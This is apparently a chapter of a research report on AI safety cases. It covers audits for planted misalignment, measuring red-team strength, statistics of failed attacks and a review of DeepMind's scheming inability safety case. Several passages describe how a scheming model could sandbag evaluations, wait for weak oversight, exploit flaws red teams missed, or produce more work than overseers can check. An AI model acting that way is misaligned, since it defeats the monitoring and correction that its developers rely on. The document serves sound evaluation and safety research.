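Anthropic cited the two 2025 exercises in its first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, as evidence that its audits would reveal dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected that this evidence was weaker than Anthropic suggested. METR was not surprised that auditors could catch behaviours as "broad, common, easily-triggered and surprising" as these, especially when they could read the training data. It thought the exercises provided little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch a much rarer or more sophisticated form of misalignment.

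An audit can easily miss a rare flaw. Suppose an audit covers 2,100 conversations, the number in Anthropic's sabotage game, and the flaw appears at random at a fixed rate. If the rate is one in a thousand conversations, the flaw has an 88% chance of appearing at least once. At one in ten thousand the chance is 19%, and at one in a hundred thousand it is 2%. Good auditors improve these odds by choosing situations likely to provoke the flaw, but only if they have some idea of what it is. The odds are worse if the model recognizes the audit and behaves well.

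METR rated this a minor issue, unlikely to change its view that the overall risk was low. It did not reject planted flaws as a method, and it suggested that Anthropic also use deliberately flawed models to check its monitoring. The obvious response is to plant better flaws, because people know the right answer in advance only when the flaw is planted.

The later games only partly address METR's concern. Anthropic's saboteurs mostly did not sabotage work unrelated to the company, and the audit found sabotage even in models that blatantly sabotaged fewer than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks. That is some evidence about uncommon flaws, but the models made no effort to conceal them. AISI's red team did try to conceal its flaws, and the investigators lost that game.

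A newer experiment also suggests that success depends on how openly a model displays its flaw. *How to train your model organism* describes audits of models with planted biases in clinical judgements, such as bias by race, gender or age. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often an auditor without access to the model's inner workings found it, with a correlation of 0.79 (1 would be perfect). An auditor's success rate on models that often state their bias is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on models that rarely do so.

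In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic relies more cautiously on evidence from deliberately misaligned training. Claim 3.2 is that, given experience with such training, severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "somewhat unlikely". Misalignment is pervasive if it affects a model's behaviour across many kinds of situation. Three other sub-claims, about earlier models, the training process and the alignment assessment, help to strengthen the conclusion to "very unlikely".

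*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post that goes through the report claim by claim, describes the argument as follows. First, Anthropic has trained models to be pervasively misaligned, but doubts that misalignment on that scale would arise without deliberate effort. Second, those models misbehaved so conspicuously that Anthropic would expect to notice. Anthropic became less confident of this after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The post's author considers Claim 3.2 weak by itself but finds the four sub-claims reasonable together.

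The second step is open to METR's objection. Conspicuous behaviour in models that researchers deliberately misaligned is poor evidence that accidental misalignment would also be conspicuous. Ordinary training could even encourage concealment, because developers who penalize the misconduct they catch may teach a model to hide it.

Anthropic's restriction to pervasive misalignment addresses part of the objection, since a flaw that affects everything a model does gives auditors many chances to see it. The report covers misalignment that appears only in particular contexts under a separate claim, and the blog post notes that the arguments for that claim are weaker. Anthropic also acknowledges, as a limitation of the report, that some misalignment of this kind may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

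## How strong a red team is and what its failure proves

The software company's reviewers stopped every harmful change for four weeks, but this is reassuring only if the red team was at least as good at getting such changes past them as the agent would be. So the company needs a way to measure the red team's strength, and then a way to use the red team's failure to estimate the risk.

### What makes a red team strong

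A red team's strength depends on its skill, time, knowledge of the defences, access to the system and computing power. A team can have enough of most of these and still fail because it lacks one.

Skill and time can partly make up for each other. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes tests in which experts tried to get models to answer dangerous requests that developers had trained them to refuse. An expert needed more than seven hours to get past one model's safeguards, and AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer. A company that hired novices for a week might have concluded that nobody could defeat those safeguards.

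Knowing the defences saves a red team time, because a team that has read how the reviewers work doesn't spend its first weeks on attacks they are certain to catch. Access determines which attacks a team can try. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's tests, Davies describes models whose weights anyone can download as about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The software company's red team had less access than the agent, since it could submit changes but not run maintenance jobs.

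Computing power matters most when the red team consists of AI agents, but the amount alone doesn't show how strong the team was. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model. The improved version reached a 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks with about 13% of the computing power that the ordinary version had needed.

### Effort to the first success

The simplest measure is how much work a red team needs before an attack succeeds. An expert defeated one model's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating the safeguards of a model released six months later took seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to find a new weakness. AISI has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested.

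These times depend on the attacker as well as the safeguards. AISI's experts attacked both models, so the difference in times is evidence about the models. Testers can assess a red team by having it attack a system that experts have already broken and comparing the times. If the experts needed 10 minutes and the company's red team needs a week, then the team's failure to get past the company's own reviewers in a month is weak evidence that the reviewers are effective.

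Luck also affects how long a system lasts. Suppose, as a rough model, that a red team has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If it attacked two equally strong systems, one would last at least five times as long as the other about a third of the time, and at least 40 times as long only about 5% of the time. AISI's gap therefore probably reflects a real difference between the systems, even if each figure comes from a single attempt, but a threefold difference between a single pair of times is weak evidence.

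The time to first success also depends on what the testers are trying to elicit. Davies reports about five hours for requests related to biological weapons and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Such times are informative only if the testers say exactly what counted as success.

Testers can also measure effort in money, which lets them compare people with AI agents. FAR.AI measured effort this way for four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Attackers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those last two, the test gives only a lower limit on the cost of a successful attack, because an attacker with a bigger budget might still succeed.

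### When new flaws stop turning up

A red team that finds many flaws gives the testers more data for estimating how many remain. Suppose the software company's red team finds 8 new flaws in its first week, 4 in the next, then 2, then 1. If the number kept halving, the later weeks would add only one more in total. Management might reasonably decide that another month isn't worth the money.

But the team would produce the same figures if it had run out of ideas while many flaws remained. The company can test for this by bringing in people who have not worked on the system before. If they find six new flaws in their first week, the first team had stopped finding flaws because it had run out of ideas. METR's David Rein, who played the "evil Claude" in March 2026, was new to Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims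 in Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

Counting flaws gives a trivial one the same weight as a disastrous one, so testers should also record how much harm each flaw would allow. Finding one serious flaw in the fourth week gives the company a better reason to continue testing than finding five cosmetic ones.

### Ratings from matches between teams

If several red teams attack several blue teams, the results can rank them all, much as tournament results rank chess players. *Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability for AI Control Research* sets out a method for this. The blue team wins a match if it catches the attack, and the red team wins if it completes the harmful task unnoticed. Setting aside adjustments for the test environment and the rules, the odds depend on the gap between the two ratings:

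odds of a blue win = 10^((blue rating − red rating) / 400)

Teams with equal ratings have even odds. A blue team rated 400 points above its opponent has 10-to-1 odds of winning, so it wins about 91% of the time. The method fits the ratings to all the results, so a developer can predict how a red team would do against a blue team it has never faced.

The researchers tried this with six models, each of which played both attacker and monitor (a model that checks another model's actions for signs of harm). With simple instructions, attackers seemed to improve slightly faster than monitors as the models became more capable. Once an automated researcher had refined the instructions for both sides, monitors seemed to improve slightly faster. The error bars were wide, so neither trend is firm. Still, the reversal suggests that a rating depends on the instructions as well as the model.

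A rating also measures a team only against the others in the pool. Adding 500 points to every team's rating would change none of the predictions, and a red team can earn a high rating by beating weak defenders. The method leaves out attacks that fail unnoticed. If 10 of a red team's 100 attempts succeed, the blue team catches 10 and the other 80 fail unnoticed, the two sides look evenly matched even though 90 attempts did no harm. A single number also doesn't show what a team specialises in. A red team with a mediocre rating may have one attack that a particular defence cannot stop, like the third attack type in the example of the two defences.

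### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A developer mostly wants to know how many flaws remain. Two red teams working separately can estimate that number with a method biologists use to count animals. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the simplest version. A biologist catches some fish, tags them, releases them and later catches some more. If half of the second catch have tags, the biologist infers that the first catch was about half of all the fish in the lake.

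Suppose red team A finds 12 flaws in the company's review process and red team B finds 10, with 6 flaws on both lists. Team A found 6 of team B's 10 flaws, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws there are, its 12 flaws imply a total of 20:

estimated total = (flaws A found × flaws B found) / flaws both found = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 are still unfound.

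With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the teams had 7 flaws in common, the same formula would put the number unfound at about 2, and if they had 5 in common, at 7. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a common refinement, the Chapman estimate, which adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result. Here the total is 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19.4 flaws. The 95% margin of error is about six flaws either way, so there may be none left to find or as many as nine.

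A more serious problem is that the method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 30 flaws. Ten are easy, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 20 are hard, and each team has only a 10% chance of finding any one of them. On average, each team will find 11 flaws, and about 8 of these will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 15, which implies that the teams have missed only one flaw. They have actually missed about 16, almost all of them hard. The lists overlap heavily because both teams found most of the easy flaws, and this overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was.

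Hard flaws therefore make the estimate too low, and these are the flaws that a highly capable scheming model could exploit but a weaker red team could not. Statisticians have developed versions of the method that allow for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts these versions into four types, according to whether the bugs are equally easy to find and whether the testers are equally able. They can reduce the error, but none can reliably count flaws that every team was bound to miss, because those flaws never appear in the results.

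The teams also have to be independent. If they trained together or favour the same method, their findings will overlap more than chance would produce, and the estimate will again be too low. If a manager gave each team a different part of the system, the estimate will be too high. Somebody also has to judge when differently worded reports describe the same flaw, and a lenient judge will find more overlap than a strict one.

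Software engineers have used the method for decades to decide when to stop inspecting a document. *"Not Used Elsewhere"* recounts that Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 review sessions in which nobody knew the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues could check the method's estimates because they had put 15 to 29 known defects into each of four documents before professionals inspected them. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), the method needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results. Few developers will pay for four independent red teams, so the estimate is most useful as a warning. If two teams find mostly different flaws, many more probably remain, but a large overlap in their findings is much weaker evidence that few remain.

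### What 300 failures prove

Often a red team finds nothing at all, and there is no overlap to work with. Suppose it makes 300 attempts and every one fails. The true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

chance that all 300 fail = (1 − p)^300

When p is 1%, this comes to about 5%, and for any higher p it is smaller. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives a quick estimate of this limit. "95% confidence" means that a rate above 1% would produce 300 straight failures less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what else the testers know.

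The red team would have to fail about 3,000 times in a row to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A single success in 300 attempts raises the limit to about 1.6%. In the earlier example, 3 of 100 harmful changes got past the reviewers, so the best estimate was 3%, but the 95% limit is about 7.6%.

All of these are rates per attempt, and an adversary may try more than once. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once with probability 51% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% against Gemini 4 Neon. The probability can be much lower if the developer notices and bans the attacker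 early, and higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

### The attack that the red team missed

The limit of 1% covers only the attacks that the red team tried. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a real scheming model would find an attack that the red team missed, and that this attack always works. Otherwise the model succeeds 1% of the time. Its overall chance of success is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%

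Most of this risk comes from the chance of a missed attack, so more trials of the known attacks barely help. If the red team ran ten times as many and cut the 1% to 0.1%, the overall figure would fall only to 5.1%. To get the total down to 1%, the developer would also have to cut the chance of a missed attack from 5% to about 0.9%.

No experiment measures that chance directly, so a developer has to estimate it from the strength of the red team, including whether the team was still finding new flaws at the end and whether a fresh team found anything. Two reasonable people could easily put it at 2% and 20%. A safety case that reports the 1% but not this estimate leaves out the larger part of the risk.

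### From a failed attack to a probability

Some reviewers would rather ask how likely the system is to be unsafe, now that the red team has failed. This depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. If reviewers thought there was a 20% chance that the system had a flaw through which a scheming model could do serious harm, they would expect 200 of 1,000 such systems to be unsafe. A red team that finds the flaw half of the time would break 100 of the unsafe systems and fail against the other 100. It would also fail against all 800 safe systems. The system would therefore be unsafe in 100 of the red team's 900 failures, or 11%.

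A red team that would find the flaw 95% of the time breaks 190 of the unsafe systems. It fails against 10 of them and against the 800 safe ones, which leaves a 1.2% chance that a system it failed to break is unsafe. The general formula, with d for the red team's chance of finding the flaw, is

chance unsafe after failure = prior × (1 − d) / (prior × (1 − d) + 1 − prior)

The table adds a much weaker red team and a more sceptical reviewer.

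| Chance that the red team would have found the flaw | Risk after failure, if the reviewer began at 20% | Risk after failure, if the reviewer began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

A weak red team's failure to find a flaw should barely change anyone's estimate of the chance that one exists. After a strong team fails, even the sceptic's estimate falls below 5%. But lowering an estimate from 20% to 0.1% would take a team that finds the flaw 99.6% of the time when there is one, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that a team was this good.

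Planted flaws offer one way to estimate d, though METR worries that they are easier to find than real ones. A developer can also hire a second team. If that team also has a 50% chance of breaking an unsafe system, independent of the first team's results, it will break 50 of the 100 unsafe systems that the first team missed, and the risk will fall from 11% to about 6%. If it has exactly the same blind spots as the first team, it will miss all 100, and the risk will stay at 11%.

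### An adversary that chooses

These calculations suit accidents better than they suit schemers, because a schemer that knows the defences will use whichever attack works best against them.

Suppose the 300 failed attempts consisted of 30 types of attack with 10 attempts each. The 1% limit applies to the average success rate across all 30 types, weighted by how often the red team tried each. For any single type, the testers have only 10 failures, which are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. To set a 1% limit for each type separately, the red team would need about 9,000 attempts, and those would still not cover any type it had not thought of.

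The model can also choose when to act. It could wait for a week when half of the reviewers are on holiday, or do nothing suspicious for a year because it has not yet seen a good opportunity. If the model is scheming, a year without an incident therefore gives the company very little evidence of safety, whereas it would give some if the model were only prone to accidents.

The model's attempts also aren't independent. An attack that works once will probably work again, and if copies of the model can share what they learn, one success may lead to many. The company therefore can't estimate the yearly damage by multiplying 1% by the number of opportunities.

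Repairs raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, and a strong red team has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The blue team repairs every flaw the red team finds. On average one flaw is left, and there is a 64% chance that at least one is. Random faults would cause far less trouble than before because most of the flaws are usually gone, but one remaining flaw is enough for a scheming model that can find it.

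### AI systems as red-teamers

Most human teams can't make thousands of attempts. If each attempt takes a person two days, 300 attempts take more than two years of one person's working time. AI agents are much cheaper. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in a recent AISI test at a median cost of $168. At that price, 300 attempts would cost around $50,000.

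If attempts are cheap, developers can also retest whenever something changes. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it against attacks that had worked in earlier rounds and ran new rounds with its latest automated red-teamers. Repeating the old attacks shows whether known weaknesses have come back. Only the new rounds can find unknown weaknesses, so their value depends on how good the automated red-teamers are.

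As recently as March, AI models were poor at judging ideas for attacks. METR reports a test in which models had to tell good ideas for getting around Anthropic's controls from bad ones. Half of the 32 ideas were good, so guessing would score 50%. The best model scored 59%. A human researcher who worked on such controls scored about 90%, though on only 12 of the questions. More capable models have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. Anyone who relies on an AI red team today needs a newer comparison with skilled people, made on the kind of system under test.

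The ratings study gives a little evidence about what people can add. The researchers gave an automated researcher human feedback while it prepared both sides of a contest between two models. The feedback improved the defence by about 50 rating points, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.33. It improved the attack by so little that the difference could have been noise. The researchers suspect that the attacking model could not carry out the better plans it received. This was a single pairing of fairly weak models, and a more capable attacker might have made better use of the advice.

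Using many AI red-teamers can also make testing look more thorough than it is. A hundred copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and blind spots. Two copies would find mostly the same flaws, and if testers treated them as independent teams, the overlap formula would put the number of remaining flaws near zero. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) cites a tool that already uses this formula to estimate how complete security audits by language models are. Such estimates will be more believable if the auditors include people and models from different developers.

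An attack may also fail because the model isn't trying. Many models refuse to carry out attacks, and according to the ratings study, a strong model that often refuses looks much like a weak attacker. Testers can deal with this fairly easily by counting refusals and switching to a model that refuses less. Sandbagging is harder to deal with. A scheming model that expected to face the same defences later would have a motive to sandbag, since every failed attack would make those defences look stronger.

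AISI found that models can sometimes sandbag when testers tell them to, and can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors. By the end of 2025, researchers had not detected a model sandbagging unprompted during testing. This is weak evidence that models don't, because researchers would also have missed a model that sandbagged well.

Even a modest chance of sandbagging changes the estimates. Suppose the red team that would find a flaw 95% of the time has a 10% chance of being made up of models that are holding back and will find nothing. Its chance of finding the flaw then falls to 85.5%. With the same 20% starting chance of a flaw, the chance that one exists after a failed attack rises from 1.2% to 3.5%. Testers can make sandbagging less likely by planting flaws for the AI red team to find and by having people attack the same system. They can also choose an attacker unrelated to the model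 they plan to deploy, since it has less obvious reason to protect that model.

### How quickly results expire

A control evaluation can stop covering a deployment when the company changes the system, as the software company did with the maintenance jobs. Its result can also go out of date if the system stays the same but the attackers improve.

The network GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, Zero Energy, is the hardest simulated network AISI has built. AISI spent five months on it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt and both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin gives the totals as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of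 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer".

The calculation for 300 failures also works for successes. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions is at least 78%. The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with these models. It still shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been misleading evidence that the network was secure against AI attackers in general.

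That evidence would soon have been out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the leading models that FAR.AI tested in July 2026, and by September the security company Irregular was testing GPT-6 Astra. The typical cost of breaking into Zero Energy then fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

A failure by the newest model can mislead too. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set of tests, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category, Elite. Three months later, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest network every time. The two organizations used different targets, so the results don't conflict. But someone who had read only Irregular's result might have expected a well-defended network to withstand the model.

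How long a result stays valid depends on who the adversary is. If outsiders might attack the system, the result is in doubt as soon as anyone releases a more capable model. In a control evaluation the adversary is the company's own agent, so a rival's new model matters much less. The result should stay valid until the company replaces the agent or somebody learns how to get better performance from it. Such improvements can come quickly. AISI needed only two weeks to raise a model's score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model.

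Defences can also weaken even if the blue team doesn't change them. Many safety measures rely on overseers being able to follow what a model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A monitor that caught 95% of attacks by last year's model may catch a smaller share of attacks by this year's, even if the new model is no better at planning them.

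A fixed date for the next test is therefore a weak safeguard by itself. A company that tests annually could have spent most of a year relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's failed attacks. The developer can instead state in the safety case the strongest attacker the red team used and its budget, and commit to a new test when the adversary could use a clearly stronger attacker. The software company would then run a new red-team exercise before each upgrade of the agent, even if the review process had not changed.

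## How a red team attacks the argument of a safety case

Repeating the exercise keeps the software company's evidence up to date, but the evidence helps only if the argument connects it to the top claim. A red team that attacks the argument checks those connections.

An outside team, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), attacked the argument of Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* praises the document's clarity but finds that it does not justify its conclusion as DeepMind worded it.

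### How the reviewers worked

Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

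Each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it, so that nobody's first impression could influence the others. Together, the notes already contained many of the problems that the later work spelled out. When the reviewers reread them at the end, they found a few important doubts that they had not followed up. One was that the safety case addressed whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to.

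The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends this attitude to counter the authors' own bias.

Their method, Assurance 2.0, comes from Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, and the computer scientist John Rushby. It combines an older notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence with an approach called eliminative argumentation. The notation lays out a safety case as a tree of claims with evidence at the bottom. In eliminative argumentation, people list the reasons why a claim might be false and gain confidence in the claim as they rule these out. Reviewers using Assurance 2.0 check whether the argument holds together, search for defeaters and then assess the doubts that remain. They should accept the conclusion only if no credible doubt could still change it.

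Assurance 2.0 also requires a justification for each step of the argument. The software company's safety case infers its top claim from two supporting claims, and that step is justified only if the two claims cover every way the agent could do harm. Assurance 2.0 would have required the company to state this as a separate claim, and someone might then have thought of the maintenance jobs.

### DeepMind's argument

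DeepMind's top claim was that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks at least one of these.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing models with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

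The safety case is much easier to make if severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. Suppose DeepMind is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the two judgements are independent. The chance that the model has both abilities is then 1%, but the chance that it has at least one is 19%. If either ability alone were enough for severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model had neither. The reviewers recommended that it do so, partly because a model with poor situational awareness might be given the information it needed during its work.

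### What the top claim covers

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. Elsewhere, DeepMind had described it as harm on a scale that matters to humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a threshold, so they chose losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based this on a New York law and a British government risk scale.

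"Internal deployment" was unclear too. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. DeepMind also did not specify what counted as the model. Besides a model, a working AI agent has tools, stored notes, permissions and people who approve its actions. The reviewers wrote their own description of such a system, with eleven components, and found that DeepMind's tests covered only the model.

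The top claim in the diagram of the argument was also broader than the claim in the text. In the text, DeepMind argued that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. The diagram left out "almost certainly" and "through scheming". The reviewers understood that DeepMind had omitted scheming on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the cause. But the broader wording lets a critic object by pointing to any route to severe harm.

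DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months. The reviewers pointed out that planning, creativity and understanding what other people believe make a model both more useful and stealthier. DeepMind was therefore trying to build some of the abilities that the argument depended on the model lacking. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state which observations would show that the safety case no longer held.

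### The reviewers' own routes to harm

Next, the reviewers worked out for themselves how a model used inside Google might cause severe harm. They were looking in particular for routes that required neither stealth nor situational awareness, since these would undermine DeepMind's first premise. They described four routes:

- A misaligned model weakens safety measures, and a more capable successor takes advantage of this.
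- Staff come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their own systems well enough to correct them.
- A misaligned model causes the harm directly.
- An employee gives a model too much access by mistake.

Staff over-reliance and mistaken access can happen without either of the two abilities, but also without a misaligned model. They count against the broad wording of the top claim, and DeepMind could answer them by restricting the claim to scheming.

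The other two routes are harder to dismiss. The reviewers thought a misaligned model could weaken safety measures without much stealth if it produced more work than people could check. They rated the plausibility of this route as low to moderate, but rising. For direct harm, they argued that the tools and information around a model might make up for part of what it lacks. They tested neither idea, so both are informed guesses about what DeepMind's threat modelling had missed.

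### Defeaters for each step

Two reviewers then went through the argument claim by claim. Each looked for defeaters in one branch and criticized the other's work. Some of the defeaters they found are rebutting, which means they give a reason to think a claim is false. Others are undercutting, which means they weaken the support for a claim that may still be true. One undercutting defeater is that DeepMind compared the model's scores with those of very few people, which is a reason to distrust the comparison but not to think the model is good at stealth.

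The published list has 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted ten of them. It had acknowledged that a model might act too fast for its overseers, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight, and that low scores might reflect sandbagging. The reviewers added, among others, the objections to "both" and to testing the model in isolation. They also thought DeepMind had set one of its pass marks arbitrarily.

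The outsiders roughly doubled the list. They also objected that DeepMind had neither resolved the defeaters it knew about nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. Small doubts can add up. If each of 20 defeaters independently had a 2% chance of being fatal to the argument, the chance that at least one was fatal would be about one in three. Many of these defeaters overlap, which would lower the figure, but a decision-maker would still want an estimate of the total risk.

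### Two accidents as counterexamples

DeepMind's first premise depends on a smaller claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this claim "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy, and looked for counterexamples.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. The reviewers attributed the harm to access to an important system and the failure of ordinary controls, and neither accident required skilled concealment.

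Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so it isn't a counterexample by their definition. CrowdStrike's accident passes the threshold and refutes the smaller claim as DeepMind worded it. This refutation still depends on the definition, because an expensive outage might not count as severe harm on the scale of humanity.

The accidents less clearly refute the premise DeepMind's argument needs, that a misaligned model could not do severe harm without top human-level stealth. They show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls and cause enormous damage, and a saboteur could in principle submit the same change and call it a mistake afterwards. But companies make vast numbers of changes, and very few turn out this badly by chance. A saboteur would therefore have to know in advance which change will pass the checks and do great damage, or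 keep trying without arousing suspicion. This ability may be much of what DeepMind meant by stealth. The accidents therefore weaken the support for DeepMind's premise but do not show that it is false.

A better test would involve people who deliberately evaded oversight. The reviewers briefly mention one such case, which they see as a failure of oversight. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion after a trader had hidden huge unauthorised bets for months. He was trying to make money, not to harm the bank, but he deceived his overseers and the loss was far above $1 billion. Whether this refutes DeepMind's premise depends on how exceptional his skill at concealment was.

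### Why the test results gave only weak support

The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if a claim were true than if it were false, the same comparison used in the calculation for a failed red team. They didn't publish numbers because these would have been highly subjective. Instead, they graded the support for each claim with words such as strong, moderate and weak.

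| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests are a good guide to the ability | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The narrow claims are about the tests themselves. Two of the five stealth tests required the model to avoid detection in fairly direct ways, and a very stealthy model would have done better on them than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The other three were less useful. One also required long-term planning, so a stealthy model could have failed it by planning badly. The results of the other two counted slightly against DeepMind's claim. In one of them, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

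Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that its own settings were preventing it from finishing a task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model that used its tools poorly might fail all nine for that reason, even if it understood its situation well.

The tests gave weaker support to the claims about deployment because a dangerous model could also have failed them. A deployed agent may have documents that describe its surroundings, notes from earlier sessions, and better tools than it had in the test. Most of the awareness tests lasted a single session, so they could not show what a model might work out over weeks. The model might also have underperformed on purpose (sandbagging).

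These grades are one team's opinions, and another team might grade differently. The two reviewers who did this work valued it because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the grades directly useful.

### Three counter-cases

A decision-maker can't tell from a list of 20 defeaters which ones matter most, so the reviewers built three counter-cases, each against a part of the argument that the conclusion depends on. The counter-cases didn't have to show that the system would cause harm.

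The first counter-case is that DeepMind relied too heavily on tests. It has six parts, any one of which would suffice if it were strong enough. The part about sandbagging is especially awkward for DeepMind, because a model with situational awareness would be able to deliberately fail a test of it and would have a motive to do so. DeepMind took no steps to rule this out. Its best answer might be that earlier, weaker models also failed, and that some partial ability should have shown up before a model became good enough to hide it.

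The reviewers also say that safety engineers typically have to show that a system capable of severe harm has a failure probability of around one in a billion. Under the rule for a run of failed attacks, showing this by testing alone would take about three billion failed attacks in a row. No AI developer could run that many tests on realistic tasks, so developers would also need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works.

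The second counter-case is about human oversight. A model needs less stealth when oversight is less effective, yet DeepMind described the oversight only in general terms, without specifying who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or who could switch the model off. The reviewers also doubted the comparison with employees. Models can produce more work than people can check, and many copies of one model may share the same fault. Overseers get tired, and may check less carefully as they come to trust a model. This counter-case seems the most damaging of the three, because DeepMind's first premise fails if the oversight is weaker than the company assumed.

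In the third, the reviewers argue that a safety case needs evidence about the organization behind a product as well as tests of the product itself. DeepMind would also have to show that it tracks model versions, protects its test software from tampering, gives someone the authority to stop a release, and employs competent safety staff. Aviation and nuclear power have similar requirements. The demand is reasonable, but most AI safety cases would fail it, so it doesn't help much in judging DeepMind's argument in particular.

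### Was the standard fair?

The reviewers call the safety case unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and they commend DeepMind for publishing the tests. This openness made the document easier to attack, since DeepMind had already noted half of the listed defeaters. Ranking developers by the number of known defeaters in their safety cases would therefore penalise those that disclose weaknesses.

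They also judged the document as if it supported a decision to deploy the model, though it may not have. They came up with 14 possible reasons why DeepMind had published it, from justifying deployment to heading off regulation. In its September 2025 framework, Google called its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only", which suggests that the safety case was research.

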